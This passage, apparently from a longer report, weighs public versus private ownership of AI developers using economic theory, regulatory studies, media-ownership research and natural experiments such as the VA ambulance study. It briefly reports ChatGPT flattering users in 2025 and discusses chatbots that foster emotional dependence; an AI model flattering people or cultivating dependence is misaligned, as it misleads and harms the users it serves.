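Hart and colleagues applied their model mainly to prisons. Private prisons in the United States were about 10% cheaper than public ones, largely because public guards earned about 15% more and labour made up two-thirds of the cost. Contracts could draw on 463 standards from the American Correctional Association, but most required a written policy without specifying its content. The rules on force and the quality of guards were especially vague.

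Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over fifteen months. The private prison reported 214 injuries, against 21 and 51 in the public prisons, and 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. The state still judged all three to be of high quality. The figures are consistent with the model, but three prisons are a tiny sample and may have recorded incidents differently, so the comparison cannot establish that ownership caused the violence.

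The same model favours private companies for making weapons, because a government can state how a weapon must perform and gains a lot from new designs. The model favours public ownership for foreign policy, because a government cannot predict what it will need and would have to pay a contractor each time it changed its mind.

A government can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason. If a private company owned the nuclear weapons, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late. A company with a dangerous frontier model poses a similar problem if its regulator can act only after the company has broken a rule. But a regulator with emergency powers could act earlier without public ownership.

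The model also assumes that the government buys the service and that nobody else can supply it. When people buy for themselves, can judge quality and have several suppliers to choose from, private owners lose customers if they cut quality, so competition gives them the right incentives without a regulator. Hart and colleagues thought this would work better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. People can judge the quality of AI in some uses but not in others. A programmer can check whether code runs, but someone asking about a symptom may never learn that the answer was wrong.

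### Regulators and the companies they regulate

Price regulation can lead firms to overinvest rather than cut costs too much, as Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described in 1962. This happens when regulators let firms earn more than their cost of capital, and some measurements suggest that US regulators do.

Suppose a regulator allows an AI company to earn 12% on its investment when investors require only 10%. The company can meet new demand by buying $100 million of chips or by paying engineers $60 million to make its existing chips do more work. If the regulator counts salaries as operating expenses, customers repay them in full but shareholders earn nothing on them. In the first year, the chips would earn shareholders $2 million more than they require, so the company would buy the chips. This bias would be especially harmful in AI, where much of the fall in costs has come from better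 software and training methods.

American health care has had both problems. According to Hart and colleagues, hospitals were at first reimbursed for whatever they spent on treatment, which was extremely expensive. Fixed fees then became more common, and people began to worry that hospitals would save money by giving worse care.

Regulators may also serve the companies they are supposed to control. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. Governments can give an industry subsidies, fixed prices and protection from new competitors. A rule that costs 100 million AI users $2 a year each would be worth $50 million a year to each of four companies. Few users would bother to fight over $2, but each company would hire lawyers and lobbyists to keep the rule.

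A costly licence for training AI models could protect large companies from competition if they could easily afford it and new ones could not. Stigler's argument is weaker when the people who lose are organised too. Banks and software companies buy a lot of AI and would notice if a rule raised its price, but nobody is as well placed to lobby for people who are too poor to buy it.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) explained capture through hidden information. In their model, Congress cannot see a company's costs and relies on an agency to discover them. If a company can do its work for $60 million, but Congress pays $100 million because it thinks the company might be inefficient, the company gains $40 million. It therefore has good reason to offer the agency's officials something, such as future jobs, to keep quiet about its true costs.

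Congress can reward the agency for revealing what it knows. It can also make the secret less valuable by paying the company $25 million plus three-quarters of its actual costs. The efficient company then receives $70 million and gains only $10 million from its secret. But it also keeps only a quarter of any new saving, so protecting the regulator from capture in this way makes the company less efficient by giving it less reason to cut costs.

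AI developers know far more than any regulator about what their unreleased models can do, and that knowledge is valuable. A regulator with its own testing staff would be harder to mislead, and those staff would not need to set prices.

### Politicians as owners

Politicians have their own reasons to misuse state-owned companies. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modelled bargaining between politicians and managers in *Politicians and Firms* (1994). A politician may want a company to employ more people than it needs in order to win the workers' votes. A private company will usually demand a subsidy for this, while a public company can hide the cost in lower profits. Hart and colleagues concluded that such patronage leads governments to keep too many services in public hands.

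They also showed that bribery, unlike patronage, pushes politicians towards privatisation. A politician can sell a prison cheaply to a private company in return for a bribe, which the company pays out of its future profits. A public warden whom officials can dismiss has no secure future income from which to pay a bribe. In their model, a corrupt politician therefore always privatises, even when public ownership would be better for society. A country has to know whether patronage or bribery is its bigger problem before it chooses between public and private ownership.

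AI developers employ far fewer people than a railway or a state airline, so overstaffing is a smaller danger. Politicians would probably ask a public AI company for other favours, such as a data centre in a particular district or a chatbot that defends the government. Changing the chatbot would cost almost nothing and might never appear in the accounts, so auditors could miss it.

### Public providers as yardsticks and rivals

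A government can benefit from owning only part of an industry. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes that a regulator set each local monopoly's price according to the costs of similar companies elsewhere. Suppose three companies each spend $10 to serve a customer. If one cuts its cost to $8, its price stays at $10, the average cost of the other two, so it keeps the $2 saving. The price for each of the others falls to $9, so they have to cut their costs too to avoid a loss.

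The method avoids the Averch-Johnson effect because a company cannot raise its price by spending more. It fails if the companies agree to keep their costs high, or if their services differ too much for a fair comparison. A publicly owned data centre could serve as a yardstick for computing, but a yardstick for models would be harder to build because a cheaper model may be a worse one.

A public AI option would create what economists call a mixed market, an industry with both public and private companies. Suppose a private monopoly can serve each customer for $20 a month, and the number of customers, in thousands, is 100 minus the price in dollars. The monopoly makes the most profit by charging $60 and serving 40,000 people. A public provider then offers an equally good service at its own cost of $30 a month.

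The private company has to charge about $30, and it serves 70,000 people. Its monthly profit falls from $1.6 million to $0.7 million, while customers gain $1.65 million. The public provider can halve the private company's price even if hardly anyone uses the public service.

If customers think the public service is worth $25 a month less than the private one, the private company can charge $55. If they think it is worth at least $30 less, the company can keep charging $60 and the public option has no effect on the price. Society gains at most $0.75 million a month in total. Unless the government values a dollar gained by customers above a dollar lost by shareholders, the public option is worthwhile only if keeping it competitive costs less than that.

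A public company can also do harm by growing too large. If it tries to maximise total welfare, it may expand until it replaces output that private companies could have produced more cheaply. Giovanni De Fraja and Flavio Delbono (1989) showed that society can therefore be better off if the public company maximises its profit instead.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

The public option in that example works because it competes with a monopoly. If private companies already compete and charge little more than their costs, a public rival has no monopoly price to bring down. Utility-style price regulation also makes most sense for a natural monopoly, where one company can produce the whole output Q for less than two companies that each produce part of it (C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of production).

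Tejas Narechania, the law professor who co-wrote the proposals for structural separation and neutrality, argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some AI applications may be natural monopolies. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost falls as use grows. A popular service also collects more data, which may improve it and attract more users. Narechania concluded that governments could regulate such applications as they regulate railways and electricity grids, and use the same powers to protect privacy and reduce errors and bias.

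Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. They estimate that training GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion, that OpenAI may spend about $5 billion running its models, and that it expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. They also say that once one company reaches full capacity, adding a second can be cheaper than expanding the first, as with factories.

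Their own figures show that AI could still pass the textbook test for a natural monopoly. One company would spend $6 billion on training and running a model for this market. Two companies would spend $7 billion in total, about 17% more, because each would have to train its own model. The comparison with a factory also fits data centres better than models, because a data centre can fill up, but a company can copy a trained model to another data centre for almost nothing.

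Goldstein and Salib are more convincing when they argue that competition may be worth the wasted $1 billion. McNish (2026) complains that lawyers and economists have made natural monopoly "possible to describe in theory but non-existent in the real world". For AI, asking how much duplication costs and what the public gets for it is more useful than asking whether the industry fits the definition of a natural monopoly.

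The cost of duplicating a model also falls quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that spending on computing for the most advanced models has roughly tripled each year. At these rates, a company that stays one year behind would pay about a ninth as much as the leader.

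Several companies follow the leading AI developers closely, and many publish open-weight models. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

User data seems to be a weaker barrier to entry than Narechania feared. Goldstein and Salib point out that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. When OpenAI relied too heavily on users' reactions in 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter people. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), from the free-market Mercatus Center, concludes that competition authorities have overstated the danger. Korinek and Vipra, who worry more about concentration, agree that user data is not the main source of better models.

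They worry that the cost of staying at the frontier could grow faster than the market, leaving room for fewer companies. They compare AI with social media and other online platforms, where many companies lost money for years until one or a few survivors could charge what they liked. They also describe a feedback loop in which the developer with the best AI uses it to build the next model faster than its rivals.

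In 2024, AI was writing more than a quarter of Google's new code, and it now does far more of the work at the leading developers. If using AI to develop AI speeds up progress, a three-month lead will matter more than it does today. Fast followers will then offer less protection against a monopoly, even if they are no further behind in time.

The layers beneath the models, such as chips and cloud computing, are more concentrated. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia supplied 98% of the graphics processors for data centres in early 2024. Narechania and Sitaraman find concentration within several layers, and also across them because the same companies often operate at more than one. Goldstein and Salib accept that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than models, but note that Google and others are challenging Nvidia.

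### Market shares, prices and switching

Forecasts of monopoly have not come true so far. Brookings' *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, the 2023 version of Korinek and Vipra's work, described forces pushing the market towards natural monopoly when GPT-4 was far ahead. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

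*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000.

| Measure | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 4,558 | 2,086 |
| OpenAI's share | 65% | 34% |
| Combined share of the four largest companies | about 95% | 81% |

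The Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% of the market within 18 months. The paper classes the market as moderately concentrated, which is correct under the 2,500-point threshold for high concentration that US competition authorities adopted in 2010. But their 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold to 1,800, and by that standard the market is still highly concentrated. The trend is encouraging, but four companies with 81% of the market could still raise prices together if the followers fell behind.

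Prices have fallen too. Korinek and Vipra report that the cost of producing a given amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-4 models fell by 92% in less than 20 months. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens, an eighth of the launch price of its earlier o3 model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that when training costs are 10% higher, prices are only about 4% higher, because companies spread the cost over more users.

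Low prices do not prove that the market will stay competitive. Companies that expect to dominate later may sell cheaply now to win customers, as online platforms did. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought that leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, which would leave little to pay for training. Unless revenue grows enough to cover training too, some of these companies will eventually have to raise prices, merge or leave the market.

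How competitive the AI market becomes will depend partly on how easily customers can switch providers. DeepSeek's growth shows that a new company can win customers quickly, but market shares don't show whether those customers left a rival or were new to AI. Korinek and Vipra expect habit to keep many people with their first provider, and flat monthly subscriptions discourage them from paying for a second. They suggest common technical standards, which would let businesses change models easily, and services that offer several models for one fee. These remedies cost much less than public ownership and would still be useful if the market proved competitive.

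Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about a natural monopoly in AI for now, even if one existed. They argue that companies innovate in the hope of temporary high profits, and that nobody, including the government, can predict which technical approach will succeed. Utility-style regulation might commit a country to one company and its approach. This is a strong argument against price control, but it says little about safety rules, which can apply to any number of competing companies.

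Competition also affects the value of public shareholdings. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts a market with several providers and near-commodity prices, in which users keep most of the benefit. Goldstein and Salib imagine four companies in 2045, each with annual revenue of $10 trillion and a profit margin of only 1%. Their combined profit would be $400 billion a year, so a public fund that owned half of each company could receive at most $200 billion a year, or about $585 for each person now living in the United States.

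A public stake in AI companies would pay far more if the companies could overcharge their customers. This would partly compensate the public for monopoly prices, but it would also give the government a reason to tolerate a monopoly.

### Which harms rules can specify

The market can deal with some faults in AI because customers notice them and leave. Rules are needed for harms that customers cannot see or that fall on other people, but a rule works only if an outsider can check whether a company has obeyed it. This is much easier to check for some AI harms than for others.

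| Harm | What a rule can specify | What is hard to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | A maximum price | Whether the company lowered quality to meet it |
| Unfair refusal of customers | Equal terms for similar customers | Whether a refusal on safety grounds is genuine |
| Intrusive data collection | Which data a company may keep, and for how long | Whether a later use of permitted data is harmful |
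| Discrimination in hiring or lending | The largest permitted gap between groups | Whether each individual decision was fair |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests before release and reports of incidents | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |
| Flattery and emotional dependence | Warnings and age limits | Whether months of conversation did a person good |
| Political slant | Publication of the instructions given to a model | What a balanced answer would be |

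Price is the easiest thing to write into a rule, but the worked example shows why a price limit alone could backfire. A company that cannot charge more can still save money by answering with a smaller model. A regulator could regularly test the service that customers receive, but the company might then do well on the tests and cut quality elsewhere.

Governments can require a process more easily than a result when they regulate dangerous capabilities. They can make a developer write a safety plan, run tests and report accidents. Prison standards worked similarly, as most required a written policy without saying what it should contain. A careless developer could comply with all such requirements. Stricter rules could name particular tests, but they would have to change as fast as the models do.

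The case for public ownership in Hart and colleagues' model applies most closely to chatbots that flatter users or make them emotionally dependent. Customers may enjoy this behaviour even when it harms them, so competition will not remove it, and a court would struggle to define it. A private company that earns more when people use its chatbot for longer has a reason to encourage the behaviour. A public provider without that reason could do better if its managers were not rewarded for the number of users.

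Political slant is equally hard to define, but the case for public ownership is weaker here. Hart and colleagues' main result assumes a government that serves the public, and the politicians in charge of a public model would have the most to gain from slanting it. Private companies can slant their models too, but users who notice can switch to a rival, and a government that owned one model among many could not stop them.

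## Statistical comparisons of public and private providers

Economic theory cannot show how often private owners cut quality or how often politicians misuse publicly owned providers, so researchers compare many providers or countries. Most use regression, which estimates how prices, costs or quality vary with ownership after adjusting for measured differences such as size or income. The estimates can still include the effects of differences that researchers did not measure.

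### Electricity costs and prices

Private companies, city governments and customer-owned cooperatives all sell electricity in the United States. Economists have compared them since the early 1960s and have mostly found small differences.

*The comparative advantage of public ownership* (Kwoka, 2005) estimates cost functions for US utilities, which are equations that predict a company's costs from how much it produces and what it pays for inputs. Private utilities generated power at lower cost, while public ones generally had lower costs in distribution, the local delivery of power to homes and businesses. Kwoka links this to the theory that public ownership suits services whose quality is hard to specify. The electricity leaving a power station is easy to define, but good distribution includes things like prompt repairs after a storm.

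In Hart and colleagues' model, public ownership protects quality but does not lower costs. The lower costs of public providers in distribution therefore need another explanation, such as cheaper borrowing or overspending by private companies.

Early price comparisons favoured public ownership, but they covered mainly large cities. *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity* covers more than 15,000 American markets, which accounted for nearly all household electricity use. At typical levels of use, public and private prices differed slightly in 1935 and hardly at all in 1940. According to the paper, private companies kept their prices down because a town could replace them with a public utility. If so, the comparison understates the effect of public ownership, since the option of a public utility lowered prices even in towns that never took it up. A government that could credibly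 offer its own AI service might also lower private providers' prices, and the more it lowered them, the smaller the difference between public and private prices would be.

City-owned utilities today charge American households less on average than investor-owned companies do, and their customers usually spend less time without power. Neither comparison isolates the effect of ownership, because cities are compact and their power lines are shorter and easier to repair than lines through forest or farmland. Even a Utility Dive opinion article that opposes switching to public power says that both public and private utilities have performed satisfactorily in the United States.

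### Cheap money and self-selected ownership

City-owned utilities generally pay no federal income tax, and most investors pay no federal tax on the interest from their bonds, so cities can borrow cheaply. Jamison's invented company, which had $30 million invested, needed $6.8 million a year from its customers. Suppose that a city owned the same plant, borrowed all $30 million at 8% and paid no tax:

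- Interest would cost $2.4 million a year, in place of the $4.3 million that the private company needed for its investors and its income tax.
- Operating expenses and depreciation would still cost $2.5 million.
- The city would need $4.9 million a year, so it could charge 28% less without running the plant any better.

Part of this saving comes at others' expense. The federal government loses the tax the company would have paid and the tax on bondholders' interest, and the city's residents take on risk that shareholders used to bear. A national government that owned an AI developer would gain nothing overall from exempting it from national tax, so researchers should remove the tax advantage from electricity price comparisons before applying them to AI.

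Governments have also tied subsidies to ownership. Only about 11% of American farms had electricity in 1935. The next year, Congress authorised federal loans for cooperatives to serve rural areas but left investor-owned companies out of the subsidies. By 1940, the number of farms with electricity had risen by 230%. Comparing cooperatives with private companies would overstate the effect of ownership, because cheap federal loans helped to produce this gain.

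A small average difference in cost between public and private utilities does not prove that ownership is unimportant, because towns may choose the form that suits them. Public utilities tend to have lower costs than private ones when they are small, partly because of tax-free borrowing, and higher costs when they are large. Most American utilities seem to have the cheaper form for their size. If so, average costs could be the same for both forms even though switching would raise costs in most places.

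The same problem would affect comparisons of public and private AI. Governments are most likely to build models where private companies serve people badly, for example in languages with few speakers. A public model for such a language would probably look expensive and weak next to a commercial English one, even if it were the best way to serve those users.

### What regulated companies earn

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, tested how well American regulators control private utilities. They studied more than 3,500 rate cases, the proceedings in which state commissions set electricity and gas prices, from 1980 to 2022. For each company, they compared the return that the regulator allowed shareholders with an estimate of the return that shareholders required:

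required return = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium

The risk-free rate is the yield on government bonds. The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general, and β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market.

Small changes in these numbers greatly affect the estimated excess return. If government bonds pay 4%, β is 0.7 and the premium is 5 points, shareholders require 7.5%, and the recent US average allowed return of 9.84% would be 2.3 points too high. If β were 0.9 and the premium 6 points, the excess would be only 0.4 points. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis therefore used several benchmarks.

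| Benchmark | How far US allowed returns exceeded it over about three decades |
|---|---|
| Formula with central assumptions | 2 to 5 points |
| Formula with assumptions that favour companies | 0.5 to 2 points |
| Formula with assumptions that favour customers | 3 to 5 points |
| Returns that British regulators allowed | 0 to 4 points |
| Rule that moves returns by half of any change in government bond yields | 0 to 1 point |

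The assumptions that favour companies imply that regulators paid shareholders far too little in the 1980s and 1990s, yet the companies kept investing heavily. That makes a substantial excess today more plausible, though its size remains uncertain.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that excess returns cost customers $7 billion a year on average, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion. The average is a little over $20 a year for each American. Only a small part of this cost comes from overbuilding, known as the Averch-Johnson effect. A return one percentage point higher was associated with 3–4% more capital, or 2–4% in the 2026 version of the paper. The extra investment in electricity was mainly in distribution, which might help explain why Kwoka found private distribution expensive.

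Companies can usually choose when to ask regulators for new prices, and they waited longer when their allowed return was generous than when it had fallen behind the market. Allowed returns therefore rose quickly when interest rates rose and came down slowly when rates fell. Regulators also tended to round returns to whole numbers, although a fraction of a percentage point can cost customers millions of dollars.

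Commissions allowed returns about 0.3 percentage points lower when they decided a case after a full hearing than when they approved a settlement. For a company like Texas-New Mexico Power, whose shareholders have about $700 million invested, that difference is worth about $2 million a year in profit. Companies may settle the cases in which they have the strongest arguments, so the hearings may not have caused the whole difference. The comparison is still one of the few measurements of whether the right to challenge a regulated company changes the outcome.

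The evidence for regulatory capture is weaker. Customers paid too much and shareholders gained, but this may have happened because regulators lacked money and financial expertise. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis have only correlational evidence on the cause. They also did not study city-owned or cooperative utilities, so they cannot say whether customers would have paid less under public ownership.

They propose remedies much cheaper than nationalisation: updating allowed returns automatically, adding financial experts at the commissions and changing the timing of cases. Timing would matter for AI even if regulators never set its prices. A developer that could choose when its safety plan was reviewed would have reason to wait while the existing terms suited it, so a regulator should set the dates.

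### Private contractors in water and waste collection

Local governments often pay private companies to collect rubbish or run water systems in the hope of saving money. Bel, Fageda and Warner (2010), in *Is private production of public services cheaper than public production?*, combined all the econometric studies of the question in a meta-regression, which treats each study's result as one observation and tests whether results vary with features such as the study's date or the service it examined. They found no systematic evidence that private production costs less.

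Combining studies in this way is more informative than counting how many found a saving. A small study can miss a real saving, and researchers may be more likely to publish striking results. If private production saved money, larger and more precise studies should detect it more reliably. The 2009 working paper reports no genuine saving of this kind. It recommends that governments pay more attention to the costs of the service itself, the costs of arranging and supervising contracts, and policies that encourage competition.

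A later count had a similar result. *More Headaches than it's Worth*, from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, lists 13 studies of waste collection published since 1980 and reports that 12 did not find private collection cheaper after allowing for competition. The centre argues against privatisation, and counting studies has the weaknesses described above, so this count adds little to the meta-regression.

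These studies mostly concern who does the work, a narrower question than who owns the assets. A city can hire a contractor to run its water system and still own the pipes. The closest AI equivalent is a ministry deciding whether to build its own assistant or buy one. The water and waste results suggest that the ministry should compare bids before expecting either choice to save money, and include the cost of staff to check the contractor's work. They provide little evidence about quality, which is harder to judge in an AI assistant than in rubbish collection.

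### State-owned newspapers and television

Broadcasting gives better evidence about capture because politicians gain directly from controlling information. *Who Owns the Media?* (Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues, 2003) traced the owners of the five largest daily newspapers and five largest television stations in each of 97 countries in 1999. On average, the state owned 29% of the newspapers and 60% of the television stations. State television's audience share was about 58 percentage points higher in the most autocratic countries than in the least autocratic, after allowing for income, schooling and state ownership elsewhere in the economy.

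The study then estimated how outcomes differed between a country with no state ownership and one with complete state ownership, controlling for the same factors and for autocracy.

| Outcome | State-owned newspapers | State-owned television |
|---|---|---|
| Political rights, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.18 | −0.12 (borderline) |
| Civil liberties, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.15 | −0.07 (could be chance) |
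| Internet access free of a state monopoly (1 = free) | −0.42 | −0.13 (could be chance) |
| Life expectancy | −9.8 years | −9.6 years |

The newspaper results are strong and hold when Djankov and colleagues exclude the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). But the table shows associations, which are not necessarily effects. Read as an effect, the last row would mean that selling state newspapers adds ten years to people's lives, which is implausible. Countries with state newspapers probably share other problems, such as weak courts or corrupt health ministries, that the regression does not fully capture. Djankov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove causation, though they see no evidence that state ownership brings any benefit.

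The television results are weaker partly because the category of state-owned television is too broad. It includes both the BBC, whose charter protects its independence, and a station in Myanmar that the army controls. In Switzerland, state stations had 89% of the audience of the five largest stations. The Turkish government jailed journalists even though the state owned none of the five largest stations there.

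Djankov and colleagues also count some newspapers as private although governments controlled them through rules:

- Singapore's government had to approve the holders of special shares, each with 200 votes, in the company that published all five of the largest newspapers.
- Malaysian newspapers had to renew their licences every year, and editors who published criticism of the government came under pressure to resign.
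- Cameroon's government stopped advertising in private newspapers that criticised it.

A law requiring chatbot companies to renew their licences every year would give ministers similar leverage over what chatbots tell people. The study cannot show that private ownership with regulation is safe from capture, because its private category includes providers under some of the worst regulation.

Informal ties can matter as much as formal ownership. In Ukraine's presidential election, the state channel UT1 gave the sitting president 51% of its first-round election coverage, and 75% of that was favourable. The private channel STB gave him 23%, of which 40% was favourable. Inter, a private channel one-third owned by the deputy speaker of parliament, gave the president 48.5%, of which 73% was favourable, close to the state channel's figures.

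Djankov and colleagues found worse outcomes where the state owned both newspapers and television than where it owned only one. They suggest that private newspapers may keep state television in check. This finding favours a public AI option that competes with private services over a state monopoly, although the comparison has the same causal weakness as the rest of the study.

### What viewers of public news know

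Studies of viewers in democracies show much better results for public broadcasting. James Curran and colleagues compared the news and public knowledge of the United States, Britain, Denmark and Finland in 2009. Neff and Pickard (2021), in *Funding Democracy*, cite this study among research linking public broadcasting to more international news and a smaller knowledge gap between richer and poorer citizens. But the United States and Denmark differ in many ways besides television. Strömbäck (2016), in *Does Public Service TV and the Intensity of the Political Information Environment*, notes that most such studies rely on national averages at a single point in time.

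People who already follow politics may be more likely to choose public channels. Soroka, Andrew and colleagues (2012), in *Auntie Knows Best?*, tried to correct for this using 2010 online surveys in Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which asked between 10 and 16 questions about current affairs, sport and celebrities. They used each person's age, education, interest in politics and use of other media to estimate how likely that person was to watch public television news at least five days a week. They then compared regular viewers with less regular viewers who had been equally likely to watch, and did the same for commercial news.

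| Country | Result for overall knowledge |
|---|---|
| Norway, Canada, Japan | Viewers of both kinds of news knew more, with a larger gain for public news |
| United Kingdom | BBC viewers knew more, and viewers of the commercial channel ITV knew less |
| Italy | Public news did worse than commercial news |
| South Korea | Little difference |

Matching works only if the researchers have measured what makes people choose a channel. Their measurements predicted that choice poorly, with an average score of about 0.12 on a scale where 1 would be perfect. The British results also suggest that matching did not remove all the differences between the people who choose each channel. BBC viewers knew more than ITV viewers about sport and celebrities as well as politics. It is hard to see how ITV's news could leave people knowing less about sport and celebrities, so better-informed people may just prefer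 the BBC.

Studies that question the same people more than once deal with this problem better, and their results are mixed. Soroka and colleagues mention a Norwegian study that found no advantage for public news and a study in the Netherlands and Denmark that found an advantage in certain circumstances. Public news probably has a real benefit in some countries, but a smaller one than simple comparisons suggest.

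*Media Freedom, Political Knowledge, and Participation* finds that people in thirteen central and eastern European countries knew less about politics where the state owned more of the media, regulated the industry more and controlled more of the content. The paper looks at all three together, so it cannot separate the effect of ownership from that of censorship.

Soroka and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these findings. Public news had the largest advantage over commercial news in countries where the law protected the broadcaster's independence from politicians and most of its money came from public funds. Italy's public broadcaster had the weakest legal protection in the six countries studied and did worse than its commercial rival. Six countries are too few to test this statistically, but the pattern fits what Djankov and colleagues found in less democratic places.

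Public television may also inform people who do not look for news, because they come across it between entertainment programmes. Soroka and colleagues cite research finding that Europeans with little interest in politics were still fairly well informed where public broadcasters were strong, while similar Americans were not. This benefit would be hard to reproduce with a public chatbot, which mostly answers what people ask.

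### Public media funding and democracy

Neff and Pickard compared public media in 33 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of democracy. Spending per person, adjusted for local prices, was $129 in Britain and $115 in Norway but only about $10 in the United States, of which $3 was public money. Total funding per person correlated with the democracy index at 0.75, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. National income per person correlated almost as strongly, at 0.73.

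Rich countries tend to have both stronger democracies and more money for broadcasting. A partial correlation removes what both have in common with income. For public funding alone, the correlation with democracy was 0.683, and the correlation between public funding and income was 0.692:

(0.683 − 0.732 × 0.692) ÷ √((1 − 0.732²) × (1 − 0.692²)) ≈ 0.36

About half of the correlation disappears. The rest could reflect a benefit from public media, or stable democracies could be more willing to pay for them.

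Neff and Pickard also tested five legal protections together. Only multiyear funding was clearly associated with a higher democracy score. Seven of the 33 countries had it: Norway, Iceland, Sweden, Denmark, Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. All seven are wealthy, long-established democracies, and New Zealand, Finland, Ireland and Canada scored above 9 out of 10 without multiyear funding. The result is too fragile to show that the funding rule itself strengthens democracy.

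The choice of countries matters here too. Neff and Pickard favoured stronger democracies, to exclude broadcasters that are mainly government mouthpieces, while Djankov and colleagues included dictatorships. Both studies can be right, because the first covers how well public media do where institutions are already fairly good, and the second is dominated by countries where they are not. The Annenberg School for Communication's own article about Neff and Pickard's study is titled *Public Media Can Improve Our ‘Flawed’ Democracy*, which claims more than correlations can support.

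Multi-year funding is easier to defend as protection against political pressure, because a broadcaster that must ask for money every year has more reason to fear offending ministers. *Public Media Autonomy and Accountability*, by Benson, Powers and Neff, compared 12 leading democracies and recommended multi-year funding, along with oversight bodies and legal charters that limit partisan influence and require diverse, high-quality programmes. A charter with published duties also gives the public a standard to judge a broadcaster by. A chatbot run by a ministry or a private company may not have one.

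Such protection lasts only as long as politicians respect it. *Why public funding still matters for journalism in a democracy*, published by Current, recounts how President Trump obtained the withdrawal of money that Congress had already approved for American public broadcasting. A sudden cut would hurt a public AI developer more than a broadcaster, because a radio station can keep going for a while with fewer programmes, while a model that nobody can afford to retrain falls behind its rivals within months.

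## Natural experiments in ownership

Statistical comparisons of public and private providers go wrong mainly because people and places choose their provider. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for example, runs its own hospitals for veterans, while most other American hospitals are private. *Post-ICU Care Trajectories and Outcomes Among Veterans* reports that, among patients who had been in intensive care, 4.4% of those who left a VA hospital died within 30 days, against 3.3% of those who left another hospital. *The Effect of Rural Versus Urban Residence on Risk of Unplanned Readmission* reports the opposite pattern among veterans who were readmitted to hospital. Within 30 days, 5.2% of those in VA hospitals died, against 8.1% of those in other hospitals. Neither result shows where a given patient would be safer, because the two kinds of hospital may attract patients who differ in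 how ill they are.

In a natural experiment, a circumstance such as an ambulance rota, a rule about driving times or the date of an election determines who gets which provider. Researchers call the assignment quasi-random when it wasn't made by lottery but is still unrelated to how people would have fared anyway. Any later difference between the groups must then come from the provider or from something else that came with it, and most of the serious objections to these studies concern the second possibility.

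### Ambulances and veterans' hospitals

American veterans aged 65 and over can usually go either to a VA hospital or to a private hospital paid by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Chan, Card and Taylor (2022), in *Is There a VA Advantage?*, used emergency ambulance rides to find veterans who had not chosen between the two. Several ambulance companies often serve the same neighbourhood, and which one answers a call depends on rotas, competition and which crew is nearest. Some companies take veterans to the VA much more often than others.

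The study covers 401,319 emergency rides between 2001 and 2014. For each ride, Chan and colleagues calculated how often the ambulance company took its other patients to the VA. They then compared veterans from the same zip code, with similar recent use of hospitals, who rode with different companies.

Suppose that one ambulance company takes 20 more of every 100 veterans to the VA than its rival. On the study's estimates, out of 1,000 similar patients, it would take about 176 more to the VA, and about 8 fewer of the 1,000 would die within 28 days. Only those 176 patients went to a different hospital, so the 8 fewer deaths must be among them, which means their death rate fell by about 4.5 percentage points.

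The VA cut 28-day deaths by 46% relative to the average death rate of 9.7%. The true reduction could be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.0 percentage points (11% to 82%), so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

The design would fail if sicker patients tended to get particular companies. Chan and colleagues predicted each patient's risk of death from age, sex, race and 31 existing medical conditions, and found no link between that risk and how much the company favoured the VA. They also found no sign that companies that favoured the VA gave patients different treatment on the way.

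Nearly all of the benefit came in the first week. Death rates in the two groups were much the same after that, so the VA did not merely delay deaths by a month. It is less clear how much of the gain lasts a full year. The paper describes the gap as stable, but it also reports a one-year gain of only 2.2 points for patients who had not called an ambulance in the previous year. A simple comparison of patients by where they arrived would be misleading at one year. By nine or ten months, more of those who had arrived at the VA had died, because regular VA users were sicker to begin with.

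VA care also cost taxpayers and patients together $2,598 (about 21%) less per patient over 28 days. Hart and colleagues' model would predict the better care but not the saving.

### What the ambulance changed besides the owner

The ambulance company determined much more about a patient's hospital than who owned it. The VA employs its own doctors, who have shared electronic records since the mid-1990s. In 2009, only 1.5% of private hospitals had electronic records in every department. The VA's funding depends mainly on how many veterans it cares for and what they need, while private hospitals earn a fee for each service.

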